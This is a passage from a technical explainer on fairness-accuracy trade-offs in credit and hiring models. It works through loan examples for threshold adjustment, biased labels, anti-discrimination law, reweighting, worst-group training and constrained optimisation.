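Equal opportunity lowers accuracy from 71 to 67.5 per cent by either route, but 650 good borrowers get loans under the first route and only 400 under the second. The second route is mostly levelling down, or closing the gap by making the better-served group worse off. The two routes tie exactly on accuracy because the example uses round numbers. Still, a lender that picked the most accurate policy satisfying equalized odds would refuse more than half of the loans group A currently gets, to avoid eight mistakes in 2,000.

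Menon and Williamson prove that, for measures such as the difference between two rates, each further step towards equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Suppose the lender wanted to raise group B's true positive rate to 78 per cent without changing group A's loans. The first 33 percentage points would mean 60 fewer correct decisions. The last 6 would mean another 60 fewer, because the lender would have to approve people who score 0.2.

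### A lower bound on error

Smola and Smola give a bound for equalized odds that holds whatever the data look like. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, a group with base rate p has a selection rate of FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). The selection rates of two groups therefore differ by

selection gap = base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

With no selection gap and unequal base rates, the true and false positive rates must be equal, and the model is no better than a lottery, as in the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues. For models between a lottery and perfect prediction, Smola and Smola prove that

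error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − selection gap / base-rate gap)

where p is now the base rate of everyone together, 0.45 in the loan example, and the base-rate gap is 0.18. If the lender wanted equal error rates and equal selection rates, at least 45 per cent of its decisions would be wrong, so it could do no better than refuse everybody. To have equal error rates and keep its present accuracy of 71 per cent, it would need selection rates at least 6.4 points apart.

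The most accurate equalized-odds policy in the table has a selection gap of 5.4 points. With that gap, the bound on the error is at least 31.5 per cent, and the actual error is 32.7 per cent. But the bound ignores how much can be learned about each applicant from the lender's data. If the selection gap equals the base-rate gap, the bound is zero, although only a perfect model could reach that bound. The bound is more useful for identifying unrealistic combinations of targets than for predicting how much accuracy a particular lender will lose.

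The paper's title refers to a broader theorem. Whenever the features of two groups have different distributions, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria of a certain general type and still violate another, even if base rates are equal. An auditor need not worry about every such violation, since Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision.

### When fairness forces a choice between groups

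The loan example allowed the lender to treat the groups separately. Many developers cannot do this, and a change that helps one group may then hurt the other. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when this happens. They describe each possible rule by its error in each group. A rule is dominated if another rule is no worse on any of three measures (the error in each group and the gap between the two errors) and better on at least one. Their fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of rules that are not dominated.

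This frontier can be longer than the usual Pareto frontier, because it may include rules that make both groups worse off but narrow the gap between them. Liang and colleagues do not endorse such rules, but include them because some people want them. In one experiment they cite, 31 per cent of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less.

The shape of the frontier depends on the model's inputs. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group's best rule gives that group a lower error than the other group. Suppose that frequent changes of address are a good sign among high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign among low-income borrowers, who move after evictions. A rule fitted to one group will then work badly for the other. With group-balanced inputs, every move along the frontier lowers one group's error and raises the other's. No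 view of fairness within their framework justifies raising both errors.

Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error even under the rule that is best for the other. This can happen when the data are more informative about one group. In the paper's numerical example, the only input is a score of 0 or 1, and the same rule is best for both groups, giving errors of 25 per cent for one and 33 per cent for the other. A developer who is not allowed to use group membership can narrow the gap only by relying less on the score. The errors become equal only when the rule ignores the score, which raises both to 50 per cent.

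A rule that uses group membership avoids that outcome. The developer can give each group its own best rule, and every other rule on the frontier raises only the better-served group's error. In the example, the first group's error would rise from 25 to 33 per cent with no benefit to the second. Liang and colleagues also show that adding group membership to the inputs never raises the worse-off group's error, whichever point on the frontier the developer prefers. This is an argument against withholding race from lending models, though it does not settle whether using race would be lawful.

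These results depend on which error the developer counts. In the loan example, group A has the higher overall error rate, with 30 per cent of decisions wrong against 28 per cent in group B. The point on the frontier that is fairest by this measure would add 20 mistakes in group B, whose good borrowers already struggle to get loans. The framework can use other measures, including false positive rates, but someone has to choose one.

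### Where equality costs nothing

A perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 100 per cent and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds without losing any accuracy. Real models are never perfect, but better information can reduce the loss. The new feature described earlier, which splits the group B applicants who have a score of 0.4, narrows the gap in true positive rates to 10 points. Equal opportunity then results in about 18 fewer correct decisions, instead of 70 fewer.

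A developer can also make error rates more equal without losing accuracy if the current model is not on the frontier. Suppose the lender's first model underrates group B and refuses all 100 group B applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.6. It makes 1,400 correct decisions, and group B's true positive rate is 22 per cent. Approving those applicants adds 20 correct decisions and raises that rate to 39 per cent. The theorems compare the best possible rules with each other, so they do not imply that making an actual model fairer will reduce its accuracy.

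### When the labels are wrong

So far the recorded outcomes have been true. If they are biased, accuracy measured against them can fall while the decisions get better. Suppose 800 people in a majority group and 200 in a minority group have identical files, and 60 per cent of each group would repay. The lender's records are correct for the majority but list a third of the minority's good borrowers as defaulters, so they show only 80 of the 200 as having repaid.

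| Policy | Correct according to the records | Correct in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the majority, refuse the minority | 480 + 120 = 600 (60%) | 480 + 80 = 560 (56%) |
| Approve everyone | 480 + 80 = 560 (56%) | 480 + 120 = 600 (60%) |

A developer who maximises recorded accuracy will refuse the whole minority. With an equal opportunity constraint, the developer will instead approve everyone, because refusing the larger group would lose more recorded accuracy. The developer will then report that fairness lowered accuracy by four points, when it actually raised accuracy by four points. But if the records had been right, the loss would have been real, and the data would have looked exactly the same. The developer needs evidence from outside the dataset to know which case applies.

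Blum and Stangl (2020) proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes completely undo bias in the training data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, restate and test one of Blum and Stangl's theorems, in which some of the minority's positive cases have been dropped at random from the training data. The missing cases make the minority look less creditworthy, so ordinary training may refuse too many of its members. But dropping positives at random does not change any rule's true or false positive rate, on average. The rule that was best on the complete data therefore still satisfies equalized odds on the incomplete data and, with enough data, is among the most accurate rules that do. The theorem requires equal true base rates, random label errors that are equally common in both groups, and limits on the amount of noise and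 missing data.

In simulations that met these conditions, the constraint worked well only with a lot of data. Akpinar and colleagues trained a simple model with seven parameters, and its decisions matched those of the best rule on average 84 per cent of the time with 300 training examples, 94 per cent with 3,000 and 98 per cent with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better whenever a fifth or less of the minority's positives were missing. When the true base rates differed, the best rule itself violated equalized odds, so the constrained model moved away from it, and moved further as the difference grew.

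Other work argues more generally that fairness and accuracy are compatible when accuracy is measured on fair data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) reports that Wick and colleagues (2019) simulated fair labels for their test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Dutta and colleagues (2020) proved that there are always ideal distributions on which the same classifier achieves the best accuracy and satisfies equal opportunity, but they did not show that such a distribution describes the actual population. Leininger and colleagues define a fair world as one in which race or gender has no causal effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal in that world by definition, so the impossibility theorems do not apply.

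This last approach combines two kinds of bias that matter differently to a lender. Some records wrongly list good borrowers as defaulters, and correcting for those errors improves real decisions. But a borrower who defaults because past discrimination left the family without savings has still defaulted. Leininger and colleagues can reasonably call that outcome unjust, and a government might decide that lenders or taxpayers should bear the loss. The loss would still occur, though, and measuring accuracy in a world without discrimination would not count it.

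Biased labels can also make equal error rates misleading. Akpinar and colleagues describe a hospital that uses past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. If minority patients had less access to care, they would have spent less than other patients who were equally ill. A model could satisfy equalized odds on the spending data and still select minority patients only when they are sicker than the other patients it selects.

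### Criticism of the trade-off framing

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. They argue that research which does so rests on unexamined assumptions: that the two are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality adequately models fairness, that researchers can measure both without considering history, and that collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy.

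Their objection to the claim that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed applies to careless uses of the theorems, but not to the theorems themselves. The conflict arises only when the labels are correct, prediction is imperfect, the groups' risks are distributed differently and the model is already close to the best possible. A researcher who measures a loss of accuracy on historical records, without checking the labels or looking for a better model, has not shown that fairness reduces accuracy. When the conditions do hold, the loss follows from arithmetic, and the lender in the example would make 70 extra mistakes however the loss was described.

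The criticism of mathematical equality is stronger. Two policies in the loan example have the same accuracy, and each has equal true positive rates across groups, yet one gives loans to 250 more good borrowers. A graph of accuracy against the gap in true positive rates would show both policies as a single point.

The label example supports their point about history, since the same records can come from a fair process or a biased one. Whether collecting more data helps depends on what a developer collects. In the loan example, more records of the same kind would not help group B's good borrowers. A new feature could help them, but only if they disclosed more about themselves to the lender.

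## Adjusting thresholds after training

A lender can keep its existing scores and close the gap in true positive rates by changing the thresholds that turn those scores into decisions, either for everyone or group by group. In the paper that proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this while losing as little accuracy as possible. Their method works with any existing score, and a developer needs only the score, group and outcome of each person in a sample to set the thresholds.

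### Finding a point both groups can reach

As a threshold falls, the lender approves more good borrowers and more bad ones, so the true and false positive rates rise together. A group's ROC curve plots one rate against the other. The loan model has four scores, so each curve has five points.

| Lowest score approved | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
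|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 44% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 78% | 9% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 93% | 38% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. No pair of fixed thresholds achieves this, except by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

Hardt and colleagues therefore let the developer choose between thresholds at random. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant in group B, using a threshold of 0.5 for heads and 0.3 for tails, group B's rates fall halfway between the two points, at 23 and 56 per cent. Changing the odds moves the rates along the straight line between those points. The lender can also move below the line by ignoring some of the information in the score. It can therefore reach every point between each group's curve and the diagonal,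 where decisions are no better than chance.

The points that both groups can reach are those where the two regions overlap. At any false positive rate, the highest true positive rate both groups can reach is the one on the lower curve. In the example, group A has the lower curve up to a false positive rate of 12.5 per cent, and group B has it beyond that.

The last step is to find the cheapest point in the overlap. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the lender minimises the total number of mistakes among its 1,100 bad borrowers and 900 good ones:

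1,100 × FPR + 900 × (1 − TPR)

The overlap has straight edges, so the number of mistakes is lowest at a corner. One corner, with rates of 12.5 and 42.6 per cent, gives 654 mistakes. Another, with rates of 37.5 and 72.2 per cent, gives 662. These are the two equalized-odds policies in the previous section's table. The lender would switch to the second, and make far more loans, if refusing a good borrower cost just 4 per cent more than making a bad loan.

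To reach the cheapest point, the lender approves 23 of every 24 group A applicants who score 0.8 and none who score lower. In group B it approves everyone who scores at least 0.6 and one in nine of those who score 0.4. Some group B applicants with a 40 per cent chance of repaying therefore get loans, while group A applicants with a 60 per cent chance do not.

Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match. If scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group is enough. The loan example needs some random choices only because many applicants share a score.

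### Allowing a small gap

With exact equality, the groups share one point, so the developer has only two numbers to find. If the developer tolerates a gap of up to r, each group has its own point and the search is harder. Cruz and Hardt wrote it as a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently because the quantity to minimise and all the limits are weighted sums. For the loan example, the programme minimises

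460 × FPR(A) + 540 × (1 − TPR(A)) + 640 × FPR(B) + 360 × (1 − TPR(B))

subject to three limits:

- each group's pair of rates lies in the region that group can reach
- TPR(A) and TPR(B) differ by at most r
- FPR(A) and FPR(B) differ by at most r

Their free software package, error-parity, solves this problem for two or more groups. In the loan example, the answers are as follows.

| Allowed gap r | Correct decisions out of 2,000 |
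|---|---|
| 0 | 1,346 |
| 0.01 | 1,352 |
| 0.056 | 1,360 |
| 0.10 | 1,368 |
| 0.20 | 1,386 |
| 0.39 | 1,420 |

Allowing a gap of one percentage point between groups saves six correct decisions, and each further point saves about two. At a gap of 0.056, the lender no longer has to choose at random. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a gap of 0.05 had the same effect.

Requiring exact equality would gain little anyway. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that even when groups have equal rates in a sample, their rates in the population almost certainly differ.

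In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) extend the approach so that a developer can also limit the gap in precision between groups. Precision is a ratio, so a limit on it does not fit into a linear programme. They therefore fix a target precision, which makes the limit linear, and solve the programme for a range of targets. Among the rules that reach the chosen rates, their method picks one that changes the fewest original decisions.

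### Raising one group or lowering the other

With a gap of 0.056, two policies tie for the most accurate. One lowers group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, and the other raises group A's from 0.5 to 0.7.

| | Both at 0.5 | B lowered to 0.3 | A raised to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (A, B) | 600, 200 | 600, 500 | 300, 200 |
| True positive rate (A, B) | 78%, 39% | 78%, 72% | 44%, 39% |
| False positive rate (A, B) | 39%, 9% | 39%, 38% | 13%, 9% |
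| Precision (A, B) | 70%, 70% | 70%, 52% | 80%, 70% |
| Good borrowers approved | 560 | 680 | 380 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 240 | 420 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 71% | 68% | 68% |

Lowering group B's threshold adds borrowers, most of whom default, so precision in group B falls from 70 to 52 per cent. The defaults cost the lender money and may leave those borrowers worse off than if they had been refused.

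Precision can differ between groups even without separate thresholds. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that applying a simple threshold to a score can produce decisions that are more reliable for some groups than others, even when the score is perfectly calibrated in every group.

Raising group A's threshold is pure levelling down because it removes 300 loans, 180 of them to people who would have repaid, and adds none for group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often level down because they measure only the difference between groups. In cancer screening, levelling down would mean missing more cancers in the better-served group.

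A lender may well prefer levelling down, because a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. In the example, levelling down leads to 120 defaults, while lowering group B's threshold leads to 420.

But taking loans away from group A is not levelling down if those loans go to group B. Suppose the lender has money for only 800 loans, the number it makes now. Moving 175 of them from group A to group B would bring the true positive rate to 58 per cent in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses for one group that do not help the other.

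One proposal is to replace the requirement of equality with a minimum rate for every group. A lender that had to approve at least 72 per cent of good borrowers in each group would lower group B's threshold to 0.3 and would have no reason to change group A's. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a higher minimum leads to more bad loans.

The size of the groups also affects whose threshold moves further. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) places the most accurate thresholds for demographic parity on either side of 0.5, each at a distance inversely proportional to its group's share of the population. If the two groups make up 10 and 90 per cent of the population, the smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far. Changing one decision shifts a small group's selection rate more, so making most of the adjustment there loses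 less accuracy. When the smaller group is the better-served one, this favours levelling down.

### When adjusting thresholds is close to the best possible

Threshold adjustment uses only an applicant's score and group. If the score is the true probability of repaying given the applicant's file and group, the rest of the file doesn't help predict who will repay among people with the same score and group. Hardt and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for any rule based on the full file, there is a rule that uses only score and group and has the same error rates in each group. Adjusting thresholds can therefore produce the best rule that satisfies equalized odds.

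They also prove a bound for imperfect scores:

error after adjustment ≤ lowest possible error under equalized odds + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the score is from the true probability. It is the largest difference, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people whose score is above the threshold and the share whose true probability is above it. If d is 0.01, the adjusted model's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. d is small only if the score is good in every group, so a model that is excellent overall but poor for a small minority may have a large d.

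Woodworth and colleagues show how badly the method can do otherwise. In a version of their example, half of all people are positive, and group membership matches the outcome 95 per cent of the time. One other feature matches the outcome 90 per cent of the time, equally in both groups. A developer who trains for accuracy alone gets a model that predicts the outcome from group membership and ignores the feature. After training, a rule based on this model's output and the group can satisfy equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, so it is wrong half the time. A model that used only the feature would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 10 per cent.

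The damage in this case comes from keeping only the model's yes-or-no output. The true probabilities would still reflect the feature. In the mostly positive group, they are 0.99 for people with the feature and 0.68 for people without it. In the other group, they are 0.32 and 0.01. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would recover the better rule exactly. A developer who plans to adjust thresholds should therefore train the model to estimate probabilities and keep the scores.

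Scores do not help in the other example from Woodworth and colleagues, where the developer limits the model to very few features, perhaps to keep it simple. The model uses group membership because it is the best single predictor, and no later adjustment can restore the feature the model left out. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers need to consider fairness during training. Both examples depend on group membership predicting the outcome better than any other feature, which seems unlikely in lending. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of the problem in their experiments on census data.

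Even an optimal adjustment may correct a score that had nothing wrong with it. Hardt and colleagues construct two scores that need the same adjustment. One combines an applicant's financial activity with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and the adjustment removes the stand-in's influence. The other uses only income, which determines who repays but differs between the groups, and the adjustment adds a correction for group membership. Scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both cases, so an audit that uses only those three variables cannot distinguish them.

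### Keeping the scores calibrated

Adjusting thresholds changes decisions but not scores. Judges and doctors often see the score itself, and an auditor may want the scores to be equally wrong in both groups. Pleiss and colleagues worked out how to equalise one kind of error in the scores while keeping them calibrated. The developer picks people at random from the better-served group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The share of people to pick is

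(error in worse-served group − error in better-served group) / (error if everyone in the better-served group had the base rate − error in better-served group)

In the loan example, good borrowers' scores fall short of 1 by an average of 0.37 in group A and 0.53 in group B. If the lender gave everyone in group A a score equal to the group's base rate of 0.54, the shortfall there would rise to 0.46, still smaller than group B's. The lender therefore cannot equalise this error and keep the scores calibrated, even by ignoring all differences between borrowers in group A.

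Better information about group B would make it barely possible. The new feature described earlier reduces the group's shortfall to 0.458, but the lender would still have to replace the scores of 98 per cent of group A.

Pleiss and colleagues also could not equalise false positive rates on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. They prove that when a solution exists, no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors, provided the developer cannot improve the score for the worse-served group. They object to their own solution because it chooses at random whose information to withhold and makes one group strictly worse off. The second problem is called levelling down, and they show that no calibrated solution can avoid it.

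### What the method needs in practice

Threshold adjustment is often the only remedy open to an organisation that buys its model from a vendor. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) note that it can work with a proprietary tool, because each new decision requires only the tool's output and the person's group. But when *Fairness Theatre* tested six adjustments of this general kind on 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, without access to the underlying model, the adjustments moved disparities between groups and did not consistently reduce them. Two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged, because the code classified groups as disadvantaged based on their size.

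Having to know each person's group is a serious obstacle in lending, where many firms don't give their modellers data on race. Some newer methods are designed to avoid this requirement. *CAFP* (2026), for example, queries the model twice for each person and averages the results, and needs no group labels at prediction time.

Random decisions are hard to defend to the people they affect. Under the most accurate equalized-odds policy, one in nine applicants from group B who score 0.4 gets a loan, and the lender could not give the other eight a reason for the difference. Off-the-shelf tools can create the same problem. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applied Threshold Optimizer to predictions about patients being treated for opioid addiction, and notes that it may return a random mixture of thresholds when fixed ones cannot meet the target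 exactly. Allowing a small gap between groups is usually the simplest way to avoid random decisions.

The developer also needs outcomes that the decisions have not changed. Mishler and colleagues give the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. In the records, a student who passed only because of a tutor looks like one who never needed a tutor. In their simulation, 60 per cent of minority students who needed a tutor already had one, compared with 40 per cent of majority students. If tutoring prevents half of the tutored students who would otherwise fail from failing, a model with a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent for both groups on the recorded outcomes would identify 59 per cent of the minority students who need a tutor and 66 per cent of the majority students who do. Mishler and colleagues adjust the model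 using estimates of what would have happened without the intervention. Lenders have a related problem because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### Where the law forbids separate thresholds

In the United States, Section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, bans group-specific thresholds for employment tests. In selecting candidates for jobs and promotions, it is unlawful to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the ..." employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991, and the Code's notes list no later amendment to the section.

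Before Congress banned separate cut-offs for different groups, the US Employment Service used an aptitude test on which minority candidates had substantially lower average scores. A committee of the National Academies recommended that the Service keep using score adjustments when deciding whom to refer to employers, possibly by ranking candidates within their own group. This has much the same effect as separate cut-offs, and the law's wording rules out both.

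Section 703(l) contains no exception for an employer that wants to reduce a disparity, but another part of Section 703 allows disparate-impact claims unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that finds a gap can still look for a better test or move the cut-off for everyone. In the loan example, a common threshold of 0.3 would cut the gap in true positive rates from 39 to 20 points, with an accuracy of 66 per cent. Lowering the threshold for group B alone would be two points more accurate and leave a much smaller gap.

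The section does not define an employment-related test, so there is some doubt about whether it covers every score a hiring model produces. An employer could not safely rely on that doubt, because section 703(m) makes it unlawful, with limited exceptions, for race or sex to be a motivating factor in any employment practice. Neither provision applies to loans, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers. That act has no similar clause on cut-offs, but it bans discrimination by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender that openly set a lower threshold for one race would be at obvious legal risk.

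Great Britain has no specific ban on separate cut-offs, but its Equality Act 2010 leaves little room for them in hiring. Section 159 lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if the candidate is as qualified as the competitor and the preference is proportionate. The employer must also not have a policy of favouring that group, and a permanently lower cut-off would almost certainly count as one. Outside recruitment and promotion, section 158 allows proportionate measures to help a group overcome a disadvantage. A British lender could therefore argue that a lower threshold for one group was lawful, but it would have to show that less drastic measures were not enough. Raising the threshold for the better-served group would be much harder to justify under section 158, because it helps nobody overcome a disadvantage.

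## Reweighting the data and constraining the training

Separate thresholds require a lender to look up each applicant's group when making a decision. Reweighting and constrained training can avoid this by using group labels only while the developer builds the model. Reweighting gives some training records more influence than others. Constrained training searches for the most accurate model among those whose gap between groups stays below a set limit.

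Removing group membership from the data often achieves little, because other features reveal it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on American census records to predict who has a high income. The share of men predicted to have a high income was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women when sex was an input, and 16.7 points higher when it was not. On Dutch census data, however, removing sex cut the gap from 35 to 18 points.

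### Weights that separate group from outcome

Kamiran and Calders proposed giving each training record the weight

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. In the loan example, half the applicants are in group A and 45 per cent of all applicants repay, so 22.5 per cent of the records would be group A repayers if group and repayment were unrelated. The actual share is 27 per cent, so the weight is 0.225 / 0.27, or about 0.83.

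| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 540 | 0.83 | 450 |
| A, defaults | 460 | 1.20 | 550 |
| B, repays | 360 | 1.25 | 450 |
| B, defaults | 640 | 0.86 | 550 |

In the weighted data, 45 per cent of each group repays, so knowing the group alone no longer helps to predict repayment. If the training software cannot handle weights, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others to match the weights. The method is easy to apply because the open-source toolkit AIF360 includes it. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare model.

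Kamiran and Calders meant the formula to equalise selection rates, not error rates, and it guarantees neither. Everyone in the same group with the same label gets the same weight, so the weights do not change how scores are distributed among, for example, the good borrowers in group B. Within each group, any fixed rule therefore has the same true and false positive rates on the weighted data as on the original data. Reweighting can narrow an error gap only if training on the weighted data produces a different rule.

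In the loan example it does not. A model trained for accuracy on weighted data approves an applicant with probability p of repaying when p times the repayers' weight exceeds 1 − p times the defaulters' weight. If the model can tell the groups apart, this amounts to a threshold of

defaulters' weight / (repayers' weight + defaulters' weight)

which is 0.59 for group A and 0.41 for group B. Nobody in group A scores between 0.5 and 0.59, and nobody in group B scores between 0.41 and 0.5, so every decision stays the same and the gap in true positive rates is still 39 points. The scores themselves do change. The average falls from 0.54 to 0.47 in group A and rises from 0.36 to 0.43 in group B, so an auditor who compared only average scores would think the problem nearly solved. With continuous scores, some applicants near the thresholds would get different decisions and the gap would probably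 narrow, but by an amount that depends on how many people happen to be there.

The weights also spoil calibration. Group A applicants with a 60 per cent chance of repaying now score 0.51. This may be acceptable if the link between group and label comes from biased records. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau whose files reflect companies' preference for white men in senior posts. But if group B really does repay less often, the weighted data no longer match the real population.

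### Weighting by size and training for the worst-off group

Developers often weight records by the inverse of their group's size, so that a small group's error rate counts as much as a large group's. The groups in the loan example are the same size, so these weights change nothing. Developers can also weight each record by the inverse of the number of records that share both its group and its label. Each group's implied threshold then equals its base rate, which in group B is low enough to approve the applicants who score 0.4.

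| Weighting | A: repays, defaults | B: repays, defaults | Implied threshold (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or by group size | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 78%, 39% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 0.83, 1.20 | 1.25, 0.86 | 0.59, 0.41 | 78%, 39% |
| By size of group and label | 0.93, 1.09 | 1.39, 0.78 | 0.54, 0.36 | 78%, 72% |

All these weights are fixed before training starts, although nobody yet knows which group the model will serve worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the weights respond to the model's mistakes. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

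minimise, over models, the largest of the groups' average losses

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a training example and raises the weight of that example's group, with a larger increase for a larger loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. A group that the model keeps getting wrong gains influence on the updates until its loss falls.

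The result depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. If the lender counts errors as the loss and treats A and B as the two groups, group A is worse off, with 30 per cent of decisions wrong. No threshold can reduce that figure, so worst-group training would not change the lender's model. Sagawa and colleagues instead define groups by combining an attribute with the label. The worst-off group is then B's good borrowers, 61 per cent of whom the lender refuses. If the lender can set a fixed threshold for each of A and B, its best choice is to keep 0.5 for A and lower B's to 0.3. The highest error rate is then 39 per cent, among group A's defaulters. Refusing more of group A's good borrowers would not reduce that rate, so this objective gives the lender no reason to level down.

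Sagawa and colleagues tested worst-group training on the task of recognising blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the training photographs showed blond men. They tuned each approach separately and measured its accuracy in the group where it was least accurate. This worst-group accuracy was 48 per cent with ordinary training, 83 per cent with weighting by inverse group size and 89 per cent with worst-group training. Average accuracy fell from 95 to 93 per cent with either remedy. In a language task, worst-group accuracy was 66 per cent with ordinary training, 65 per cent with weighting and 78 per cent with worst-group training. Weighting apparently overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

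Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for simple models with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, some set of fixed weights gives the same result as worst-group training. They also point out that finding those weights requires solving the worst-group problem anyway. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

### Why weights can fade in large neural networks

Those results depended on preventing the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues let the networks fit practically every training photograph, as is usual, accuracy in the worst-served group was only 41 per cent under both ordinary and worst-group training.

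A weight multiplies an example's loss. Once a network fits every example, each loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 1.25 or 0.86 makes almost no difference. The same network then minimises the average loss, any weighted loss and the worst group's loss. Its failures appear only on new photographs, when training can no longer correct them.

The theory is clearest for data that a straight line can separate perfectly. Training then ends at the line with the widest margin between the two classes, whatever the importance weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) shows this on synthetic data. In its experiments on a standard set of small images, networks trained with different importance weights made different predictions early in training and similar ones by the end. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect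 larger models less than smaller ones, and that changing the form of the loss, instead of only multiplying it by a weight, can restore the effect.

Weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70.

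They explain the difference with a simplified network whose training they can solve exactly. The time this network takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the table of training labels. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, distinctions among the common classes are √R times as strong, so with R = 10 the network learns them about three times as fast. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size cancel this advantage exactly, but they don't change the final network.

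This favours stopping training early, or penalising large parameters so strongly that the network cannot fit everything. When Sagawa and colleagues used such a penalty on the photographs, worst-group accuracy was 87 per cent with worst-group training and 38 per cent with ordinary training. With early stopping, the figures were 88 and 25 per cent. Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied rare labels, not groups of people, but the argument about vanishing losses is the same for both. That argument matters less for a typical credit model, because people with near-identical files often have different outcomes and a modest model cannot fit them all.

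### Putting a price on the gap

Instead of choosing weights and hoping that the gap closes, a developer can state the permitted gap and let the algorithm find the weights. The problem is then

minimise error(h), subject to gap_k(h) ≤ c_k for every k

where h is a model, each k is one constraint and c_k is its limit. Equal opportunity in the loan example needs two constraints, one for each direction: group A's true positive rate may not exceed group B's by more than c, and group B's may not exceed group A's by more than c.

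The standard way to handle such limits is to attach a price λ_k, zero or higher, to each one and add the charges to the error:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λ_k × (gap_k(h) − c_k)

This sum is called the Lagrangian. It adds a penalty when a model exceeds a limit, based on the size of the excess. The penalty weights are hard to choose because the gap remains if they are too low, and the model loses accuracy unnecessarily if they are too high.

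Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find them through a repeated game between two players, both of them parts of one algorithm. The learner picks a model to make L small, and the price-setter picks prices to make L large. Each round has four steps:

1. The price-setter announces a price for each constraint. In the first round all the prices are equal.
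2. The learner turns the prices into a weight for each training record and trains the model that minimises the weighted error.
3. The algorithm measures how far this model breaks each limit on the training data.
4. The price-setter multiplies the price of each broken constraint by a factor that grows exponentially with the violation, and then rescales the prices to keep their total within a fixed bound. This update is called exponentiated gradient.

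The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing from its average play so far. The algorithm outputs the models from all the rounds. For each new person, it draws one at random and uses that model's decision.

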